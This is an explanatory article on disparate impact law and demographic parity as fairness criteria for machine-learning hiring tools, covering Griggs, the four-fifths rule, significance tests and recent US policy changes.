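# Disparate impact as a standard of fairness in machine learning, and proportional representation in training data

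## The disparate impact view and where it came from

Disparate impact is a concept from American anti-discrimination law that researchers have adopted as a standard of fairness in machine learning. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race or sex. Where the law covers such a practice, it is unlawful unless whoever uses it can justify it. Under the machine learning standard, a system is unfair when its decisions favour some groups much more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that and even if the system has no record of who belongs to which group. A related claim is that groups should appear in training data in proportion to their numbers, because models tend to work badly for kinds of people who are rare in their data.

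Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for an engineering job, and a program recommends 300 of the men and 100 of the women for interview, or half of the men and a quarter of the women. The program recommends everyone with five years of unbroken employment and doesn't use sex as an input. Fewer women meet this requirement because more of them have taken time out to raise children. The result may be fair, since the same rule applied to everybody. Its fairness might instead depend on whether unbroken employment has anything to do with being a good engineer, or on how many of the rejected women would have done the job well. Or the gap may be objectionable in itself, whatever explains it.

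According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), Amazon began in 2014 to build programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars, using patterns in ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. The programs marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the programs to remove these effects, but the programs also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and the company eventually abandoned the project. The case illustrates bias against women but does not measure it, because Dastin gives no figures for how many men and women the tool favoured. Dastin's inside sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the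 tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### How a model turns records into decisions

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe how institutions represent populations as tables, with a row for each person and a column, or *feature*, for each measurement. Institutions then assume that people not yet in the table will follow the patterns found in it, which the book calls a leap of faith. In *supervised learning*, the kind of machine learning relevant here, one further column holds the *label*, which is the outcome to predict, such as whether a past employee received good reviews. A training procedure searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as few errors as possible on the *training data*. Developers keep some rows back as *test data* to measure how well the rule works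 on people whose data was not used to fit it. A rule that sorts people into classes is a *classifier*. Many classifiers first produce a *score*, often between 0 and 1, and then use a *threshold* to turn the score into a decision.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games, and measurements of their play serve as the features for a classifier. For each position, the positive training examples are at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role, and the negative examples are random profiles from the pymetrics database. The classifier scores each applicant and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications fall below that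 threshold, and with about 2,400 applications per position, a person is unlikely to review them.

Race and sex are *protected attributes*, meaning that the law or an ethical standard forbids unjustified disadvantage based on them. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If *A* stands for the protected attribute and *Ŷ* = 1 for a favourable decision, the selection rate of group *a* is P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*). Among the 40% of pymetrics applicants who stated their race, the selection rates were 58.3% for white, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants. These rates are averages over very different jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about one in ten had a gap against Black applicants that was large enough, and statistically significant enough, to count as adverse impact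 under US enforcement guidance. This happened even though the system's inputs were records of game play and its makers tried to remove such disparities from each model.

A group's *base rate*, unlike its selection rate, is the share of the group that truly has the outcome in question, or P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*), where *Y* is what actually happens (or would happen). Anyone with the records can calculate selection rates, but base rates are much harder to measure, since nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a label may be only a rough stand-in for the outcome that matters. The pymetrics label, for example, marks who currently holds a job, not who does it well. Base rates matter because they help show whether a gap in selection rates comes from errors. If 40% of the men and 40% of the women applying to the engineering company would make good engineers, a rule that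 selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women is getting something wrong. If the true figures are 50% for men and 25% for women, a program could be right about every applicant and still select men at twice the rate.

The last term is *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Unbroken employment is a proxy for sex in the engineering example. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* lists educational background, commuting distance, word choice and employment gaps among the features hiring tools use to sort people without using race explicitly. Training keeps whatever helps the model reproduce the labels. If the labels differ between men and women, features that differ between men and women become useful, and deleting the column for sex does little as long as other columns carry much the same information.

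### Griggs v. Duke Power

The idea that a neutral rule can discriminate predates its use in machine learning. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Until it took effect in July 1965, the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma for transfer out of Labor. New employees now needed a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests to work in any other department. A few months later, the company let existing employees without diplomas transfer to the better departments if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks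 were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals found no sign that the company had adopted the requirements to exclude Black employees, and concluded that the law therefore permitted them. In 1971 all eight participating justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse that part of the judgment. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court accepted that the company may have meant no harm, since it had offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of high-school training for staff who lacked it. The Court held that Title VII nonetheless covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intentions do not make a requirement lawful if it excludes a minority and cannot be shown to relate to the job. Duke Power could not show that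 its requirements did. It had never seriously studied the matter, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well without diplomas.

The Court's figures on the size of the effect were indirect. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included Duke Power's two tests. Neither pair of figures was for applicants at Dan River. This hardly mattered because the gaps were so wide, but the choice of which population to count matters much more when gaps are smaller.

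Under *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even without discriminatory intent, unless it can be justified. In Teaching American History's text of the opinion, the Court says Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. The Court reads the statute as requiring the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". An employer may therefore keep a test on which one group does much worse, provided that the test measures fitness for the work. The idea was named "disparate impact" only later, and courts and Congress have since turned it into a legal test with several stages.

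### From aptitude tests to data mining

Disparate impact doctrine does not require intent, which makes it appealing when software makes the decision. Swisher recounts the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through the screening platform Workday and got none. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote in 2026.

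Solon Barocas, who studies the social implications of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst did the most to bring the doctrine to machine learning. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argue that data mining can discriminate even when its programmers aren't prejudiced, because an algorithm is only as good as its data. Their most accessible account of how this happens is their evidence to the EEOC, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, in which Barocas and Selbst (2015) go through the steps of building a model and explain how each can introduce disparity.

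Disparate impact can start with the choice of target. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define that word by something measurable, such as sales or length of service, and each reasonable definition may favour different groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) summarises a well-known case from medicine. A program used to pick out American patients for extra care predicted their future health costs as a substitute for how ill they would be. Black patients face more barriers to care and so generally cost less, which means that even accurate predictions of cost would tend to understate their illness. They made up 17.7% of the patients the program selected, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

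Labels can be wrong even when the target is well chosen. If managers have rated disabled workers below others who performed equally well, the training data will include those ratings as correct labels. This is *label bias*, a systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs by group. It is hard to detect because the test data usually come from the same managers and contain the same error. Barocas and Selbst add a subtler case in a footnote, in which a hostile workplace has made some people perform worse. The records are then accurate, but a model trained on them will still perpetuate the effects of that hostility.

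Proportional representation concerns how training data is sampled. An employer's files may contain few members of a group because the firm used to turn them away or never recruited where they lived. Underrepresentation does the most harm when the signs of ability differ between groups. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do, a model will mostly learn to favor the younger employees' credentials. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the example, which Barrett retells in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, of a program that learns to tell real names from fake ones. If real names in the population are mostly short and common, the program will tend to reject the genuine names of a minority whose names are long or unusual.

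The available features may also be too coarse. Many employers lean on the reputation of an applicant's university, which conveys little about job skills and passes over capable people from groups that seldom attend the famous ones. Better information often exists, but it costs money and the name of the university is free. And then there are proxies, which cause trouble even when the target, labels and sample are all in order. Evolv, a firm that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance is also a proxy for race, and Evolv left it out. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious way to say how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying. (They also consider employers who pick proxies on purpose to hide their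 prejudice, but think this the smaller danger, since intentional discrimination is already hard enough to prove that few would need the disguise.)

Barocas and Selbst divide these problems into those caused by models that are "not good enough" and those caused by models that are "too good". A model trained on a skewed sample makes mistakes that a better model would avoid. Evolv's distance measure belongs to the second group, because it predicted what the firm wanted to predict. Disparate impact law is difficult to apply to such cases. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. Data mining is designed to find such relationships, so Barocas and Selbst worry that Title VII would appear to permit its use.

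### The argument for proportional data

Put the concern about unequal outcomes together with the concern about skewed samples, and an argument for proportional training data follows fairly naturally:

1. A fair system does not give groups very different outcomes without justification.
2. A model predicts less accurately for a group that is scarce in its training data.
3. Less accurate prediction gives that group worse outcomes.
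4. So training data should represent groups proportionally.

The opening premise is a moral claim that comes from *Griggs*. The claim that scarce data harms accuracy is empirical, and the examples of older workers and unusual names show how it could be true but not how often it is. Inaccurate predictions don't necessarily lead to worse outcomes for a group. Suppose a model knows so little about a group that it gives all its members roughly the group's average score. A threshold above that average excludes nearly all of them, including the excellent candidates, while a threshold below it admits nearly all of them. The errors are equally large in both cases, but the group as a whole loses selections only in the first.

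A proportional data set may still contain too few examples of a small group for a model to learn from. A group that makes up 2% of the population will make up only 2% of the data. If the problem is too few examples, the remedy might be to collect far more than a proportional share.

The moral premise also does not depend on the claims about data. Duke Power had no training data, and one can condemn its diploma rule without any opinion on how models learn. Someone who objects to Evolv's distance measure has no particular reason to ask for more representative records, since these might only establish the link between distance and quitting more precisely. Conversely, a hospital may want a program that detects skin cancer equally well on dark and light skin, and so insist on plenty of images of both, without believing that it should refer equal shares of each group for treatment. Even an employer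 who thinks fairness means only equal treatment, in which no one is handled differently because of a protected attribute, has a motive to repair a skewed sample, because, as Barocas and Selbst point out, a faulty model overlooks people who would have been good at the job.

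## The legal test for disparate impact

An American court finds disparate impact only after three stages, and the burden of proof changes sides at each one. An employer therefore does not break the law merely because its software selects men at twice the rate of women. Disputes about the doctrine, including the current one between the federal government and a group of states, are largely about how demanding each stage should be.

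### The three stages

Congress wrote the three stages of the test into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. First, the plaintiff must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, restates these stages and argues that the EEOC has been applying them unconstitutionally.

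In the engineering example, the rejected women would have to identify the requirement of five years of unbroken employment and show that it, rather than the interviews, for example, produced the gap between 50% and 25%. Identifying the practice is harder when a model has combined hundreds of features into one score. Under Title VII, if a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This rule could presumably apply to a screening model.

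In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required an employer at the second stage only to produce evidence of a business justification, and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991, so the employer must now persuade the court that the justification holds. But Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so the outcome can depend heavily on how a judge interprets them. A judge might require the engineering company to have evidence that people with unbroken careers make better engineers, or might accept that recent experience is a sensible thing to want.

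In 1978, the EEOC and three other federal agencies set a strict standard in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. An employer can do this by showing that scores correlate with performance at work (criterion-related validity), that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist (content validity), or that it measures a trait the job demands (construct validity). The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34, 19 and 25 "essential" items of documentation for these three kinds of study, respectively. If the labels in the test data measure performance at work, a developer who shows that a model's scores predict them has already done much of a criterion-related study. If the label is current employment, as it was for pymetrics, a correlation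 would show mainly that the model can find people who resemble the existing staff.

At the third stage, the rejected engineers might propose that the company count total years of experience and ignore breaks. They would have to prove that this works as well as the old rule, which is hard because they have neither the company's records nor its software. In lending, by contrast, regulators may ask a bank for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024).

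### The comparison population

A disparity is measured against a comparison population, and the choice of that population can settle a case at the first stage. Watkins and Chen give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. One could compare the share of firefighters who are women with the share of women in Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or in New York City as a whole, where they apply from. The choice may make little difference for sex, but it can make a large one for race.

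Suppose a fire department hires 100 people, and 20 of them belong to a minority that makes up 30% of the city's adults but only 22% of those with the required medical certificate. If the department had hired at random from all adults, the number of minority recruits would differ from the expected 30 by 10 or more about 4% of the time. If it had hired at random from certificate holders, the number would differ from the expected 22 by 2 or more about 70% of the time. The result is therefore suspicious only when recruits are compared with all adults. The plaintiff might reply that the certificate requirement is the barrier, in which case comparing recruits with certificate holders ignores the effect in dispute.

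In *Wards Cove*, the plaintiffs showed that an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly non-white and its other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the other workers should have been compared with qualified people in the labour market for those other jobs. In *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020), two Black men lost job offers because of past convictions and relied on national figures showing that Black Americans are more likely to have convictions. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because the figures might not hold among people with the education the jobs required. Other courts have accepted general population figures in similar challenges.

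Records of actual applicants avoid some of this guesswork, and a company that screens by software has many of them. It must still decide which applications to count together. Pooling all the pymetrics positions puts Black applicants' selection rate at 0.90 of white applicants'. That gap looks mild, but it hides adverse impact in about one position in ten. Applicant records can also understate a barrier if people who expect rejection never apply. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap may therefore count as adverse impact when the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying.

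### The four-fifths rule

The agencies that wrote the Guidelines use the *four-fifths rule* to tell serious gaps from trivial ones. They compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and generally see evidence of adverse impact if the first is below 80% of the second. The first rate divided by the second is the *disparate impact ratio*, so the threshold is 0.8.

In an example from the agencies' official questions and answers, which Watkins and Chen reprint, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios of the last three rates to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact. The example assumes that every group makes up more than 2% of the local labour force.

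The 80% rule began in California, where the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a committee of 32 professionals in 1971 and published the resulting guidelines the next year. Watkins and Chen found no official reason for choosing 80%, but they did find an account of the drafters' meeting in a practitioner's handbook. According to this account, the drafters wanted a proper statistical test but knew that the consultants who would enforce the guidelines couldn't carry one out. They also disagreed about a simpler threshold, with some favoring 70% and others 90%, and settled on 80%. If the ratio was 80% or more, nobody would have to run a significance test. Watkins and Chen describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it fits the rule's later use. By 1978, when the rule entered the federal Guidelines, the EEOC faced an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed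 a way to choose among them.

The agencies stated in their questions and answers that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition". Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 may still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has brought in minority or female candidates who are unlike the usual applicants from their group. The recruiting exception protects employers whose ratio falls because they recruited widely among people who seldom apply.

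### Significance tests

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does, by asking how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if selection had nothing to do with group membership. For two groups, the usual calculation is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. By convention a result is statistically significant when *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance would bring about less than 5% of the time. The Supreme Court used a similar yardstick in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), where it referred to differences of more than two or three standard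 deviations.

Suppose an employer selects 300 of 600 applicants from one group and 70 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and their ratio is 0.70. The employer selects 370 of the 800 applicants in total, so the overall rate *p* is 0.4625 and the standard error is 0.0407. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by the standard error gives a *z* of about 3.7. The table compares this case with two others.

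| First group | Second group | Ratio | Below 0.8? | *z* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 600 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | Yes | 3.7 | Yes |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Yes | 1.0 | No |
| 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 47,500 of 100,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 | No | 11 | Yes |

In the first case, both methods give the same result. The second case has the lowest ratio of the three and the weakest evidence. If the employer had selected one more person from the second group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. In the third case, the ratio is close to 1, but chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 2,500 people.

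At the first stage, the plaintiff must show that a practice caused a disparity, and a low ratio from thirty applications could be due to chance. This is one reason courts give more weight to significance tests. Another, according to Watkins and Chen, is that the tests are more consistent. A plaintiff can also succeed at this stage when the ratio is high. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of Black officers tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white officers. The pass rates were around 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, but the appeals court held that the difference was significant enough to satisfy the first stage. The four-fifths rule seems unable to flag a test that nearly everyone passes, even if one group fails it four times as often.

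Significance tests also have limitations, because *z* depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. With selection rates of 50% and 47.5%, *z* is only 1.1 if each group has 1,000 applicants, but it passes 1.96 at about 3,100 each. Software that screens millions of people will produce significant differences in almost any comparison, many of them too small to matter to a court. A small employer, by contrast, can reject most minority applicants for a year without a significant result. The Guidelines partly address this by allowing evidence from a longer period. If the employer in the second case repeated its figures for five years, it would have selected 50 of 100 and 15 of 50, and *z* would be 2.3.

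Experts can also disagree about which test to use. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert found a significant disparity with a chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to the *z* calculation. The other side's expert used Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, and found no significant disparity. For the second case in the table, the chi-squared test gives a 30% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, and Fisher's test gives 44%. None of these tests can show whether a disparity is justified. A significant disparity may reflect a real difference in qualifications, but the employer must prove that difference.

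### How software turned a screening rule into a definition

Computer scientists adopted the four-fifths rule without most of the surrounding legal framework. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes, divided by the majority's, is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen describe how this formula differs from the Guidelines. It treats the ratio as conclusive, while the agencies treat it as evidence. It also extends an employment rule to decisions of any kind, compares two groups instead of several racial groups, and uses the majority as the point of comparison instead of the group with the highest rate.

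The last change can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants, 65% of Asian applicants and 41% of Black applicants, and most applicants are white. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.82 compared with the majority, but 0.63 compared with the most successful group, which is the comparison the Guidelines require. Changing "less than 0.8" to "0.8 or less" also means that the Hispanic ratio of exactly 0.80 in the agencies' example would now count as disparate impact. The result also depends on which outcome one calls favourable, because the ratio of rejection rates generally differs from the ratio of selection rates, as the Boston officers' results show.

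Software packages for checking the fairness of models then spread the threshold. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, treats any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including disparities in error rates, which the Guidelines' rule does not cover. IBM's AI Fairness 360 suggests the same range in a tutorial on medical spending. Audit-AI, a toolkit from pymetrics, described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn neither calls the ratio "disparate impact" nor recommends a threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there and, finding none, took 80% from IBM's toolkit. Together the packages had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022.

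Watkins and Chen worry that companies will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance. An employer that selects 50% of one group and 41% of another, with 5,000 applicants in each, passes with a ratio of 0.82. But the difference in selection rates has a *z* of about 9, so a court might well find the first stage satisfied. Companies can also make the mistake of altering the data until the ratio rises above 0.8 and considering the problem solved, without finding out which practice caused the gap or whether the job requires it.

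The legal part of this criticism is persuasive, because the agencies explicitly rejected using the rule as a definition. The evidence that the confusion has done damage is weaker. Download counts don't show how people use a package, and Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data yet on how the people concerned are affected. They also grant that Feldman and colleagues adopted 0.8 for "notational convenience only", and that it is difficult to prove that the Feldman paper caused the toolkits to adopt it.

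### What the federal government has withdrawn

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He also directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes such liability (quoted in McGuireWoods, 2025). The order's effect on a rule against disparate impact depends on whether an agency or Congress made the rule.

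The administration can more easily remove disparate impact from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, because agencies added it by regulation and Congress never wrote it into the statute. According to the text of the Justice Department's new rule in the Federal Register (2025), the first reference to a practice's "effect" appeared in model regulations of December 1964, more than six years before *Griggs*. The new rule, published on 10 December 2025, removed four provisions from the department's Title VI regulations, including the main one against criteria that have a disparate impact. The Labor Department made a similar change in 2026 for the programmes it funds. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the department cited the statute's original meaning, constitutional concerns and compliance costs. Since the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander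 v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such regulations, little protection against disparate impact remains under Title VI once an agency repeals its own.

Title VII is different because its disparate impact provisions are in the statute. The EEOC can still change how it reads and enforces them, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 gave it legal grounds for doing so. Several withdrawals followed:

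- The EEOC rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action with effect from 6 July, as National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026) reports.
- The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to file reports on the demographic make-up of their workforces.
- The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July, but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices relate to the job.
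- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, dated from 2012.

The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, are likely to be rescinded next. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC has noted that its rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Nor would it remove a definition that binds courts, because the EEOC says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

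Without the Guidelines, employers would lose detailed, if laborious, guidance on how to defend a test, and plaintiffs would lose some leverage over employers that keep poor records. The Guidelines allow an agency to infer adverse impact when an employer has failed to keep the required data and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labour market.

### The administration's reasons and the states' reply

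The executive order says disparate impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The Office of Legal Counsel builds a constitutional argument on this, starting from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government, and that a law does not violate that guarantee merely because it affects one race more than another. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, the Office argues, and an employer that is liable for such effects and finds the defence expensive or uncertain can protect itself by using race in its decisions until outcomes balance across groups. The Office concludes that since government may not discriminate by race, it may not push employers to do so. The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam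 because white candidates had done better.

The Office concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact is used to detect probable *intentional* discrimination. It would therefore make all three stages of the test harder for plaintiffs. The plaintiff would need firm proof of causation from the start. The employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements would be presumed to relate to the job. Any alternative would have to work as well at no greater cost or burden, and a reasonable doubt on that point would favour the employer.

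Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. Their main legal argument is that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. They also deny that the doctrine demands equal results, because it applies only to unjustified disparities, and what counts as a justification depends on the needs of the particular business or profession. They agree with the Office that looking at effects helps expose disguised prejudice, but add that it also removes needless barriers that nobody intended. They trace such protections to the New Deal and consider them constitutional.

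Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, applies the same reasoning to software in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can explain. She sees the civil rights question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Under the Office's standard, an employer could probably avoid much of that question, at least for products like the pymetrics games, which resemble aptitude tests.

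*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for the administration because the Court, without finding any intent to discriminate, ruled against two kinds of requirement that the Office would now presume to be job-related. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was serious, whatever the trial court found, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the Court was suspicious, but the Court gave a different reason for its ruling. The Office has firmer support in two later cases, *Wards Cove* and a 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based on statistics alone would drive defendants to adopt quotas.

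Both sides have a point about the incentives. The attorneys general are right that a disparity only opens the inquiry, but an employer deciding whether to risk a lawsuit will also consider the cost of winning it, and 34 items of documentation add to that cost. The example of one fire department is not enough evidence to show how often employers respond by balancing their numbers and how often by finding a better test.

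### What still binds

The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Individuals can therefore still sue employers for disparate impact, although with less help from the government. A judge who found the Office's reasoning convincing could adopt it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional. The Court has also recognised disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 2005 and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

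Derek Mobley's case against Workday is a private suit of this kind. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, though not the employer, had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged forty and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. Neither ruling decided whether the software disadvantages older people. The administration's argument is less of a threat to the age claims than to the race claims, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside the age discrimination statute. Courts are also less suspicious of classifications by age than of classifications by race.

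States can enforce their own civil rights laws and write new ones for algorithms. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination to include unlawful differential impact as well as treatment. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

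European Union law has a similar concept called *indirect discrimination*. Under the EU's equality directives, this occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of, for example, one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". No intent is required. The directives contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and a claimant may be able to show a disadvantage without statistics, since it is enough that a practice *would* have that effect. Once the claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the employer. The employer must then also address alternatives, because a practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would do. The rejected engineers would therefore be better placed in the EU, where the company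 would have to explain why it could not have counted total years of experience.

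## Equal selection rates as a statistical criterion

Courts treat a gap in selection rates as the start of an inquiry. Many computer scientists treat closing the gap as the goal, because a developer can write equal selection rates as a formula and impose it on a program. This criterion is *demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity. It requires that, for any two groups *a* and *b*,

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*)

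Equal selection rates are popular partly because researchers often find them the easiest fairness criterion to work with mathematically, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. The criterion also requires no information about who was qualified. An auditor can check it with just a list of decisions and each person's group. This is useful because the true outcomes may be too sensitive to share, as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*.

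### Ratios and differences

Selection rates are almost never exactly equal, so developers measure how far apart they are. If *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most favoured group and *s*₂ is that of another group, there are two common measures:

- disparate impact ratio = *s*₂ / *s*₁
- parity difference = *s*₁ − *s*₂

Under demographic parity, the ratio of two groups' selection rates is 1 and the difference is 0. Otherwise the two measures can give opposite impressions, particularly when selection is rare. An employer that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, far below four-fifths, but a difference of only one percentage point. An employer that selects 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83 and a difference of 15 points. The ratio compares a woman's chance of selection with a man's. The difference shows how many more women would be selected at the men's rate, which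 is 10 of every 1,000 who apply to the first employer and 150 of every 1,000 who apply to the second.

A tolerance for the difference in selection rates can easily be too loose. *Classification* describes versions of demographic parity with slack ε, which require either *s*₂ ≥ *s*₁ − ε or *s*₂/*s*₁ ≥ 1 − ε. When ε is 0.2, the ratio version matches the four-fifths rule, but the difference version lets an employer select 15% of men and no women. A similar problem arises with Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) treats an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome, which 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women have. The difference is 19.5 points, just within the tolerance of 0.2, but the ratio is 0.36, well below the 0.8 that the ratio version requires.

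Both measures are estimates when they come from a sample. In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) work out the margin of error for the ratio. In German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, the ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data do not establish a ratio below 0.8. But the whole interval is below 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

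### Predicting group membership from the other features

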